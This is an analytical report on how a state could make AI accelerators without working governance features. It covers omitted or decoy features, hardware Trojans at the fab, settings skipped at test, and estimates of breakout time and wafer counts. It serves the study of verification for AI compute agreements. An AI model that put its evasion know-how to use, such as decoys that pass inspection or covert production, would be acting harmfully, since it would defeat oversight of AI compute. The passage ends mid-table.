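# Making AI chips without governance features instead of defeating the features on existing chips

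## What are governance features on AI chips, and why might a state make chips without them?

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to multiply large arrays of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The largest models need tens of thousands of accelerators at once, and only a few companies can make good ones. Researchers and some governments therefore want to use the chips themselves to check or limit how their owners use them. A governance feature is a function in or attached to an accelerator that reports, verifies or limits its use. Many papers call this a "hardware-enabled mechanism".

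Someone who wants to escape a governance feature can attack a chip that has one, for instance by opening the chip and reading out its secret keys. A state that controls a chip factory or a design team can also make new chips that lack the feature, or chips on which it is inert, meaning present but with no effect on what the chip can do.

### Who makes an accelerator

A chip's designer, such as Nvidia, AMD or Google in the United States or Huawei in China, decides which circuits the chip has. Its engineers describe the logic in code, and software turns that code into a netlist, which lists the logic elements and their connections, and then into a layout, the geometry that the factory prints. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. Any governance feature that needs its own circuits has to be in the layout by then, because nobody can add circuits to a finished die.

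A chip factory is called a fab, and a foundry is a company whose fabs print other firms' designs on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan prints most of the world's best accelerators. Its newest processes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the accelerator die. Without it, the die would be idle most of the time for lack of data. A packager then joins dies and memory into one working part, and TSMC does much of this work too.

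Every accelerator loads low-level software, called firmware, when it starts. A small part of the chip, the root of trust, holds secret keys and checks that the firmware carries a valid signature. Whoever has the signing key, usually the designer, decides which firmware the chip will accept, and can therefore change or remove any feature that exists only in firmware without making new chips.

The United States has most of the designers and signers, Taiwan does most of the leading-edge fabrication and packaging, and South Korea makes most of the HBM. China is trying to do all of this domestically and already produces its own accelerators.

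### The main kinds of feature

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A one-millisecond round trip puts it at most 150 kilometres away. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, and real networks are slower than light, so the estimate is usually loose. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

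An operating licence is a signed permission with an end date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in which a chip needs an unexpired licence to run computations above a certain size. The paper also suggests requiring the chip to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working. Either way, whoever issues the licences or updates can shut a chip down by not issuing any more.

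A limit on linking chips lets each chip connect at full speed only to a small, fixed group of others. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results over fast links, so a chip limited this way is still useful for modest jobs but nearly useless for a large training run. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Nvidia has already sold a chip with a related but cruder limit. In 2022 it cut the chip-to-chip link speed of one model, the A800, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay under American export limits.

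The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip, all its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the work (for example, that training a model took fewer than some number of operations) without revealing anything else about it. Its firmware can also enforce rules, including the licences and location limits above. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. Optionally, it also blows many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but expect early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

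All four features work only on chips that have them. From a location check, the verifier (the state or international body that checks compliance) learns only about the chips that respond. A chip without this function sends no response, and if it came from an undeclared production line, it won't be in any registry either.

### What exists in December 2026

The features on chips sold today are far weaker than the ones in these proposals. Nvidia's current data-centre chips check that their firmware is signed and support attestation, which cryptographically proves to a remote server what firmware a chip is running. Nvidia also offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a small program on the operator's servers streams measurements to a cloud service and uses attestation to confirm the integrity of the GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells).

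Nvidia first offered the service to customers as an "optional service". On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the tool against smuggling, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It gave no start date. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server measurements and signal delay to check whether they are where they should be, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes. That is a small share of the GPUs in use, since Nvidia sells millions a year.

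Fleet Intelligence can only observe GPUs. Tom's Hardware pointed out that even if Nvidia learned from it that some GPUs had reached China illegally, the company could not switch them off. Nvidia opposes giving its chips that capability. In August 2025 it wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025), arguing that hackers would find and use them.

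Signed firmware and attestation already ship on AI chips, and location reporting is software that one company has started to require from some of its customers. Expiring licences, adjustable cluster limits and flexHEGs are still proposals. An accelerator with no limit on its use is therefore the ordinary product today, and a state that makes one breaks no agreement. The problem arises only if states later agree to rely on stronger features.

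### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025 against chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version on 26 March 2026. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), that version would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt security mechanisms, which could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The office expected the work to take ten extra officials and $12 million up to 2031.

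That March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls that company representatives reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account. Nothing was put in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

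With each version, the Chip Security Act has set later deadlines and weaker requirements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) found that the March text moved the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to one year. Stronger mechanisms were compulsory in the original, but under the March text Commerce "may" require them, in the worst case about four years after enactment.

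The latest full text bears the date 28 June 2026. It is an amendment to the House's annual defence bill by Representative Bill Huizenga, who also sponsored the original (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Where the March version demanded mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", this one demands them only as far as they are consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write within 210 days. The definition of a mechanism is broad enough that a periodic inventory would count, with no change to the chip whatever. The amendment also has a list of things that it does not direct Commerce to do:

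- require anything that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on use outside a permitted area)
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware
- apply the rules to a company that only fabricates chips and does not design them
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States

In July 2026 supporters in Congress moved to put the measure into the defence bill with two other export-control bills, and Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according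 to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December the final text had not appeared, though it was perhaps only days away. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably become law in some form.

Even at full strength, the requirements would not affect a state that makes its own chips, because they apply only to exporters of chips under American control. One clause in the June text seems to reflect this limit. It lets Commerce waive the requirements for American exports if, among other conditions, the world market has a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the requirements do not cover.

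### Why a state might leave the features out

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG series, examine how states could get around an international agreement that relied on these devices. They distinguish tampering with the devices from using large stocks of chips that never had the mechanism, which a state could build up by hoarding legal chips or by "secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the flexHEG mechanism". They count sabotage at the factory, which produces a device that looks normal but has compromised protections, as tampering. For a state weighing its options, however, sabotaging a feature at the factory is similar to omitting it, because both require control over design or production and both yield new chips instead of altered old ones.

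A flexHEG device can reject a change to its own rules if the change lacks the agreed approvals, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing in the system would stop a country with independent chip production from starting to make chips without the protections the agreement requires at that level of performance. They say the states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need the features, so that staying in the agreement remains worthwhile for everyone who could leave. They also note that such chips are a threat only if the aim is to uphold a norm everywhere. An agreement that covers particular computers in a particular data centre can ignore chips elsewhere, though they think most real policy goals need some assurance about the whole world.

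The obvious motive is to train a model that the agreement forbids, or to run one in a forbidden way. Expiring licences add a second motive. If a government leaves the agreement and other states can withhold renewals, its existing accelerators could stop working within one renewal period (three months in the example above) unless it can defeat the feature on each of them. It would then want a supply of chips that need no renewal. A state with no plan to cheat might want the same supply out of distrust. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips, it could exploit deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict those chips in unexpected ways. To outsiders, a government with that fear would look much like one preparing to break the rules. Cost is a weaker reason, since Aarne and Petrie treat an overhead of 5 or even 10% of the chip's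 price as tolerable.

### Breakout, in the open or in secret

In arms control, breakout means leaving or violating an agreement to gain a capability it forbids, and breakout time is how long that takes. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. For AI chips, the forbidden capability is a working cluster of some size outside the agreement's control. A single chip without governance features gives a state almost nothing, so breakout time lasts until enough of them are packaged, installed and connected.

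The state's task in that time depends on whether it acts in secret. In an open withdrawal, it announces that it is leaving or simply turns the inspectors away. Only speed matters then, so the state can run its best fab at full capacity and build the data centre in plain view. But its foreign suppliers can cut off memory, spare parts and machine servicing from the first day, and its rivals can race ahead with their own chips or threaten force. The breakout succeeds if the cluster is running before those responses take effect.

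In covert production, the state formally stays in the agreement and must also avoid detection, both at the fab and anywhere else the project leaves traces. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors visit registered fabs at random while intelligence agencies look for unexplained new buildings, front companies and AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. Secrecy limits volume, since a state can divert only as many wafers as it can explain away. But nobody will retaliate until they suspect something, so a project that would be far too slow in the open might be fast enough in secret.

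A state can also combine the two. Design work needs engineers, software and computers, and is far less visible from outside than a production line. A government could prepare a layout without the features while still a member in good standing, perhaps stockpile some HBM, and withdraw openly once the design is ready for the fab. Its rivals would start counting from the withdrawal, after much of the work was done. Any estimate of breakout time therefore has to state whether it starts at the decision to break out or at the moment when others could first have noticed.

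## In what ways can a new chip lack a working governance feature?

A chip can end up without a working feature in five ways between the first design code and the finished server. The designers can leave the feature out, or include it without connecting it to anything that matters. The fab can print something other than the approved layout. The people who test the finished dies can fail to load the keys and settings that switch the feature on. If the feature is a separate part, the assembler can leave it off the board. A chip with an inert feature is more useful for cheating than a chip with no feature, because it can sometimes pass as compliant and the other cannot.

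### Left out of the design

A state could keep making accelerators like today's, which have no guarantee processors. It would need a design team and a fab willing to make the chips. If the team starts from a design that has the feature, removing a self-contained block is the easiest step. The team must then rework the layout around the gap, check that the whole chip still functions, and order new masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer.

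Anyone who gets hold of a chip made without the feature can tell that it is missing, because the chip can't sign a reply to a location check and images of the die show no circuit block for the feature. A state acting in secret would have to keep these chips away from inspectors or describe them as something else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that an untrusted designer might state false performance figures. Their concern is with calculating how much computing a data centre has done, but a false figure could also put a powerful chip below the level at which an agreement requires the feature. They suggest comparing new devices with known ones or, for a precise answer, scanning the chip to work out how many operations it does per clock cycle.

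### Present, but a decoy

A chip can contain a sound root of trust that has no influence on the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility about open-source designs, which many people see as the way to build trust between rival states. Shavit recommended such designs for that reason in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and noted that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate an open-source root of trust called Caliptra. Publishing a block's design lets outsiders check the block but not the wiring around it, so the verifier still has to confirm that the chip depends on its root of trust.

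A decoy governance feature can also work on only part of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers an attacker who writes software that uses only the paths through the chip that no authorisation circuit controls. That attacker is looking for gaps in an honest design, but a dishonest designer could leave the gaps there on purpose.

To build a decoy feature, the state needs the chip's designers, as it does to leave the feature out. A decoy is probably somewhat more work because it has to survive inspection, but it lets the chip hold genuine keys and sign statements that look genuine. To detect the decoy, a verifier has to trace the chip's connections or test how the chip behaves, for example by letting a licence lapse and seeing whether the chip stops.

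### Changed between the design and the wafer

In this case, the approved design has a working governance feature, but the fab makes a different one. A deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuits is called a hardware Trojan. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers who study these Trojans often assume that the untrusted party is the manufacturer or the company that assembles and tests the chips. The state needs people at the fab or where the masks are made, but the designer doesn't have to know about the change.

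However, a fab receives only the chip's geometry, not the code that explains it. To tamper with the feature, its engineers would have to work out which shapes make it up on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, alter them without breaking anything else, and produce at least one new mask. The mask, the records of its use, and any difference between the printed chip and the approved layout would all be evidence of tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the equipment in fabs that make guarantee processors, so that printing a different design would need authorisation from a representative of the international body.

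Remote checks may not help against a change like this. When a chip reports which firmware it is running, the report comes from firmware, some of which is burned into permanent memory during manufacture. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware might hide its malicious properties, in which case someone has to examine the memory physically.

### Not activated at test

After fabrication, a tester checks each die and typically loads its keys and settings into memory that can be written only once. A state could keep a governance feature from working by having a setting skipped or changed at this step, which takes hardly any new work and no new masks. It would need the cooperation of whoever runs the test and, if outsiders don't know about the setting, help from the designer.

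Intel computers have a real example of such a setting. They contain the Management Engine, a small controller that can access most of the data on the machine and that owners cannot fully remove. In August 2017 the Moscow security firm Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns it off. The setting is called HAP, after the High Assurance Platform, a security framework of the US National Security Agency. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reports Intel's explanation that it made the modification at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the American programme, and that the modification had limited validation and no official support. Intel therefore provided a way to disable a built-in function on ordinary chips because of a government's needs. The aim was apparently to close a security hole rather than to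 escape anybody's rules, but the same engineering could disable a governance feature.

An image of the circuits would look identical with the setting on or off, so a verifier has to read the settings and know which ones exist. In Intel's case, the public didn't know. An inspector who finds an unlocked chip also can't immediately tell whether someone was careless or cheating. Apple, for example, mistakenly shipped laptops with Intel's Manufacturing Mode still enabled, and fixed this in a software update after Positive Technologies reported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks*.

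### Left off at assembly

If the feature is a separate part, the state can leave it out by involving only the assembler, or by diverting accelerators before they reach one. The accelerator needs no redesign. The missing part is obvious on inspection, and a verifier should count more accelerators leaving the fab than finished devices.

China has openly done something like this with the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip usually found on a computer's motherboard. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* dates China's ban on foreign TPMs to 1999 and attributes it to national security concerns. Manufacturers adapted to the ban. For example, Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that customers in mainland China cannot use the integrated TPM but can install a TPM or Trusted Cryptographic Module adapter.

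The consequences of leaving out the TPM depended on who checked for it. Microsoft required a TPM for Windows 11, so many Chinese users could not install the operating system. Intel made an exception to its own rules so that computers for China could carry its vPro business brand without a separate TPM, according to a reply on Intel Community.

### Control of the designers or control of the fab

A state that controls a chip design team can leave out a governance feature or replace it with a decoy, and it usually holds the firmware signing key too. It still needs a foundry to make the chips, and a foundry under inspection might refuse a layout that lacks the feature. A state that controls only a fab can choose what to make, but it needs an accelerator design. If it alters a foreign design, the foreign designer still holds the signing key.

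A dishonest designer is a worse problem for a verifier than a dishonest fab. When only the fab is suspect, the verifier can compare the chips against the designer's layout. If the designer is also untrusted, Baker and colleagues note, the verifier must check both that the hardware matches the claimed design and that the design has no backdoors. The verifier also needs a secure way to revoke keys, so that the designer cannot abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

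States may help design the governance feature. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) worry that a participating state could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. Because the flaw would be part of the approved design, every chip would have it and still match the design exactly. Petrie and Aarne consider such weaknesses very hard to rule out with confidence.

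### One processor, one block or thousands of blocks

A state's options here depend heavily on where the feature sits. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy. A separate guarantee processor would take longer, but it would be quicker than one built into the accelerator because other companies could make it and fit it to existing accelerators. They estimate two to four years if integration is straightforward. But if the processor is a separate part, every production run includes accelerators that lack it, at least briefly. If all of an accelerator's traffic has to pass through that part, an accelerator without it cannot communicate until something else carries the traffic. They suggest using the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider cluster, for this job. That is practical for deployment, but ordinary controllers already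 do the same job without any guarantee logic, so I expect a state could find a substitute fairly easily.

If the governance feature is a block on the accelerator die, it is on the same masks as everything else, so every die has it, and a state that wants dies without it needs a new layout. This approach would take effect slowly. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding such hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A single block is also easier to disconnect. Spreading the logic through the chip makes it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest a dedicated block with a published design.

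Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the feature much further, with thousands of small authorisation blocks across each accelerator. Each block controls one simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right at a junction. It has a usage allowance that is zero when the chip powers on, is topped up by a licence, and falls by one with every operation. To get a licence, the block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a signed licence valid only for that number. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its operation and the computation around it fails. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

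Someone trying to unlock a finished chip would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the logic beside them. A designer could alter all of them with one change to their shared source code. The difficulty for a fab is somewhere in between, and Petrie suggests mixing several block designs and physical layouts to give it more to find and alter. Petrie's design also hardwires the public key that checks licences into the circuit. This removes one opportunity for misconfiguration at test, though some of the proposed backup blocks rely on secrets that somebody must load after manufacture. In case a state takes part in design or manufacture, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the chips. The thousands of blocks are therefore a strong defence for deployed chips but a weak one against making new chips without a working governance feature.

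### Hygon's replacement of AMD's cryptography

A new chip can also keep a security function but put it under someone else's control. In 2016 AMD licensed its first-generation Zen processor design to joint ventures with Chinese partners for what was originally $293 million. According to *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020), a company in which AMD held 51% kept the core design and sent its Chinese sister company, Hygon, floorplans but not the underlying code. Hygon proposed changes, AMD's engineers approved or rejected them, and GlobalFoundries made the chips.

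One change was to the function that encrypts virtual machines to protect them from other software on the same server. Feng (2019), in *[PATCH 0/6] Add Hygon SEV support*, told Linux developers that Hygon's version followed AMD's workflow but used the Chinese national algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 in place of the usual international ones. Hygon got a foreign vendor's security function rebuilt to Chinese standards without controlling the core design or a fab. But it needed AMD's consent, and the arrangement was fragile. In 2019 the United States put the joint venture on its Entity List, which ended AMD's help and restricted orders from GlobalFoundries.

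Cutress and Wilson concluded that this had ended the project, but Hygon carried on. OpenAnolis' *Add support to identify PSPCCP/NTBCCP on Hygon 4th CPUs* covers a fourth generation of processors with several versions of Hygon's own secure virtualisation. CNCF (2025) describes a security system running on that platform in production.

### What such a chip loses

A chip proves its identity with a chain of certificates that ends at a key the checker already trusts. For AMD's server processors, that key is the AMD Root Key, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. In Hygon's published code, *chain.rs* ends the chain at a Hygon root key instead. A checker that accepts only AMD's root would reject a Hygon processor, however similar the two designs are. An accelerator made outside an agreement would be rejected in the same way, unless the state had obtained genuine keys for it.

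Compliant chips could encrypt their traffic to keep other chips out of a cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed protocol, the operator first declares which devices in the cluster may exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, either from an outside authority or in a local table. It then generates a session key for its own traffic and encrypts that key so that only the approved devices can read it. An unapproved chip never gets a session key and receives only scrambled data.

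Baker and colleagues worry about mixed clusters, where malicious chips exchange data without logging it or a malicious processor gives a compliant accelerator unlogged instructions. They propose that each compliant chip require a verifier-signed certificate showing that its neighbours run the required protocol. Later challenges or encryption would confirm that nobody had replaced a neighbour. A decoy with genuine keys might still pass these checks, which is the main reason a covert programme would make one.

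A state that copies a foreign design also needs working software for it. It must either obtain firmware signed by the foreign designer or change the part that checks signatures and maintain its own firmware. Hygon's experience suggests that even approved changes cause problems. Its processors no longer accelerated the common AES encryption standard, and their scores on AES tests fell sharply. The Hygon developer mayuanchen explained that Linux needed a special driver for Hygon's built-in TPM because it used a private interface. Hygon also asked Linux developers to support its new cryptography. Bonzini (2019), replying for the virtualisation side, did not know whether the algorithms were secure and said Hygon would first have to convince the community that they were.

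A state with its own chip designer and software, as China has in Huawei, already signs its own firmware and would lose much less. Membership checks also matter little to a state that builds a whole cluster from its own chips, since none of those chips needs to run the check. The checks do matter to a state that has too few new chips for a useful cluster and would want to combine them with the compliant chips it already has.

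## How long does it take to get from a design to a working cluster?

If a state that is breaking out wants *N* accelerators, the time it needs in months is

*T* = *D* + *M* + *W* + *P* + *N* ÷ *R*

*D* is the time to design or redesign the chip, *M* the time to make the first masks, *W* the time a wafer spends in the fab, and *P* the time for packaging and testing. Together they make up the wait for the first finished chip. *R* is the number of accelerators the state can finish per month, so *N* ÷ *R* is the wait from the first chip to the last. The data centre has no term because the state can build it while the chips are in production, although a late power connection would delay the whole cluster.

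*D* depends mostly on whether the state re-runs an older design from before the features existed, revises a current design so that the features are missing or inert, or designs a new accelerator.

### Designing the chip

A company that designs a custom chip from scratch typically needs 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. But OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño, its first chip, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes that no advanced high-performance custom chip has ever taken less time. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom to run models rather than train them. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

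The nine-month figure probably leaves out some earlier work. Nine months before November 2025 was February 2025, when Reuters' sources already expected OpenAI to tape out its first chip by the middle of the year, according to TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025). OpenAI may have dropped one design and begun another, or it may have started counting late. A state that still has to hire its designers should expect closer to 16 months, and possibly a lot more. Such a state might also lack the help OpenAI had from Broadcom, which reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

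Delays are common too. Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator slipped from mid-2025 into 2026, reportedly because OpenAI demanded design changes, simulations were unstable and chip designers kept leaving (Killian, in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*).

Revising a current design is quicker. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes a family of accelerators that gains a new chip roughly every six months, even though hardware often takes two years to get from planning to production. Meta builds each accelerator from chiplets, small dies that sit together in one package, and replaces only some of them each time. Successive generations overlap, so each chip may take longer than six months to develop, but Meta says it can improve a single chiplet "in months rather than years".

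Removing a governance feature should be easier than most of Meta's upgrades, because the state doesn't need the revised chip to be any faster. One to six months seems a reasonable guess for *D*, with the low end for disconnecting a self-contained block and the high end for removing it altogether. If the feature is on its own chiplet, the state can leave the compute dies unchanged.

Reusing an older design makes *D* zero, but only if the state's fab has already made that chip or a very similar one. A chip's layout is specific to one fab's process. Making the chip with another company's process requires redoing most of the physical design from the netlist, which is a large part of the work on a new chip. Older chips are also slower, so the state needs more of them. If the old accelerator has a third of the performance of a current one, *N* triples.

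### From tape-out to a finished chip

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* cites a survey that put the average time to make one mask at about 7 days for 28 nm chips, with 9.5 days expected at 10 and 7 nm. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, but a mask shop can work on several at once and the fab can start before the last ones arrive, so two to three weeks is a fair assumption for *M*.

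The fab takes much longer. It builds a chip layer by layer, in 600 to 1,000 steps or more for advanced logic. Semiconductor Engineering gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, or 0.8 in the best fabs. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers and takes about 40 days. A 7 nm chip made without EUV has 80 to 85 layers because the fab has to split the finest patterns over several masks. A wafer then takes 64 to 128 days. Michael Lercel of ASML, which sells EUV machines, expected EUV to cut that by at least a month.

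These estimates predate the use of EUV in volume production, and newer processes have added steps. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 5 nm process at about three months and its 3 nm process at much longer. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for 2 nm. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* found that fab cycle times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that would double them in five years. Three to four months is a reasonable value for *W* on any process that could make a competitive accelerator, though it may be slightly low.

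A state in a hurry could cut the time wafers spend queuing for the next machine, which is most of their time in a fab. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that plans mass production in 2027, promises to process 2 nm wafers in 50 days, or 15 days for urgent lots, but it hasn't yet shown that it can do this in volume. An urgent lot is fast because it overtakes the others, so priority can speed up the first samples but not every wafer at once. To speed up the whole run, the state would have to keep fewer lots in the fab. The average time a lot spends in the fab equals the number of lots inside divided by the number started per month, so with 12,000 lots inside and 4,000 starts a month, each lot spends an average of three months there. A fab running well below capacity has short queues but finishes fewer wafers, so the state would get its first chips sooner and might get its last ones later.

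High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to make than the accelerator die. According to 2024 TrendForce figures reported by TweakTown, HBM takes over six months from wafer start to final packaging. If the state started its memory and accelerator wafers on the same day, the finished dies would wait two months or more for memory. It can avoid this wait by ordering memory during the design work or by stockpiling it.

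The best estimate for packaging and testing, *P*, is roughly six to eleven weeks. TechNode gives about six months from tape-out to a finished chip, or less for a customer who pays extra, and the masks take two to three weeks of that and the wafers three to four months. Jalapeño fits the six-month figure well. Shan and colleagues published their results nine months after its tape-out, and by then OpenAI had been working with actual chips for three months.

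If the first chips don't work, the company has to find the fault and restart the process, TechNode notes. Restarting would take a state roughly another six months, plus the time for diagnosis. A careful company therefore tests samples before it starts volume production. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator taped out in October 2025, according to Shan and colleagues, and Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) dates the first production shipments to August 2026, ten months later. A state could save perhaps four of those months by starting its production wafers at tape-out, without waiting for test results, but it would risk having to scrap everything in the fab. That risk is much lower for a lightly revised design than for a new one.

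### Wafers and memory for 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is large, but it would be only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million such chips worldwide.

The monthly output *R* is the smallest of three numbers:

- good dies per month divided by dies per chip, where good dies are wafers × dies per wafer × yield
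- HBM stacks per month divided by stacks per chip
- the number of chips the packaging line can assemble per month

Take the die of Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 mm². A wafer is a disc 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm², so dividing the areas gives 87 dies. But dies are rectangular and the ones at the rim are incomplete. A standard approximation for a die of area *A* subtracts those:

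dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ *A* − π × 300 ÷ √(2*A*) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

This example assumes that half of these dies work. Each wafer then yields 31.5 good dies on average, so 100,000 accelerators with one die each take about 3,200 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that a TSMC fab with ten EUV machines could process around 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, so 3,200 wafers would be about six days of its output. A smaller line that could spare 1,000 wafers a month would need just over three months.

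| Assumed yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Months at 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.4 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 31.5 | 3,200 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 7,900 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 15,900 | 15.9 |

Yield falls quickly on large dies. If defects land at random and any defect ruins a die, the yield is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the average number of defects per die. A 50% yield on this die corresponds to about 0.085 defects per square centimetre. Twice as many defects would cut the yield to 25%, and four times as many to about 6%. Real accelerators do somewhat better because designers include spare circuits. For example, Meta's MTIA 300 has redundant processing elements, so a die with a few broken ones is still usable.

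Smaller dies also help. With the same defect density, a die half the size would have a yield of 71%, and about 140 would fit on a wafer. With two of them per accelerator, a wafer would produce nearly 50 accelerators instead of 31, if splitting the die took no extra area. It would take some, since the halves need circuits to communicate, and packaging would be harder. A chip with two full-size dies, like Nvidia's Blackwell, would need twice as many wafers, about 6,300.

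A memory shortage can delay the cluster even if there are enough dies. An H100 has five working HBM stacks, so 100,000 similar accelerators need 500,000. If the state can get 50,000 stacks a month, it can finish 10,000 accelerators a month and will need ten months. At 50% yield, 1,000 wafers a month would supply dies for three times as many accelerators, so more wafers or a better yield would not speed up production. A stockpile of 250,000 stacks would cut the ten months to five.

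Memory is scarce even for Nvidia, the richest buyer. In August 2026 the company called memory pricing conditions "extreme" and said it expected supply to be a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Packaging could be the limit instead, because no other company can currently match TSMC's scale and yield, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

### Installing the chips

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw around 100 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10 megawatts corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. Shan and colleagues observe that grid connections repeatedly take longer than the hardware or the building, which is why some AI companies generate power on site. A government can give its own project priority for power, and can prepare the site throughout *D*, *M*, *W* and *P*.

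Construction can be quick once power and chips are available. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in a former appliance factory in Memphis, and said construction took 122 days. Those chips and their software were mature, whereas with a new chip engineers also have to get the firmware, drivers and networking to work. Microsoft's *Maia 200* says models were running within days of the first packaged chip's arrival, because the company had tested much of the system in advance. It also says that getting from first silicon to first rack took less than half as long as in comparable programmes. If the state installs chips as they arrive, the cluster could be ready within weeks of the last delivery.

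### Totals for the three starting points

The table adds up the time each step takes for 100,000 one-die accelerators, assuming 1,000 wafers a month, a 50% yield, enough memory and packaging, and no failed tape-out. The wait for the first chips of a new design ranges from six months to the ten months Rubin took, depending on how much testing comes before volume production.

| Starting point | Design | Wait for first production chips | Time to accumulate 100,000 | Total |
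|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run an older design | none | 5–6 months | 3 months | 8–9 months |
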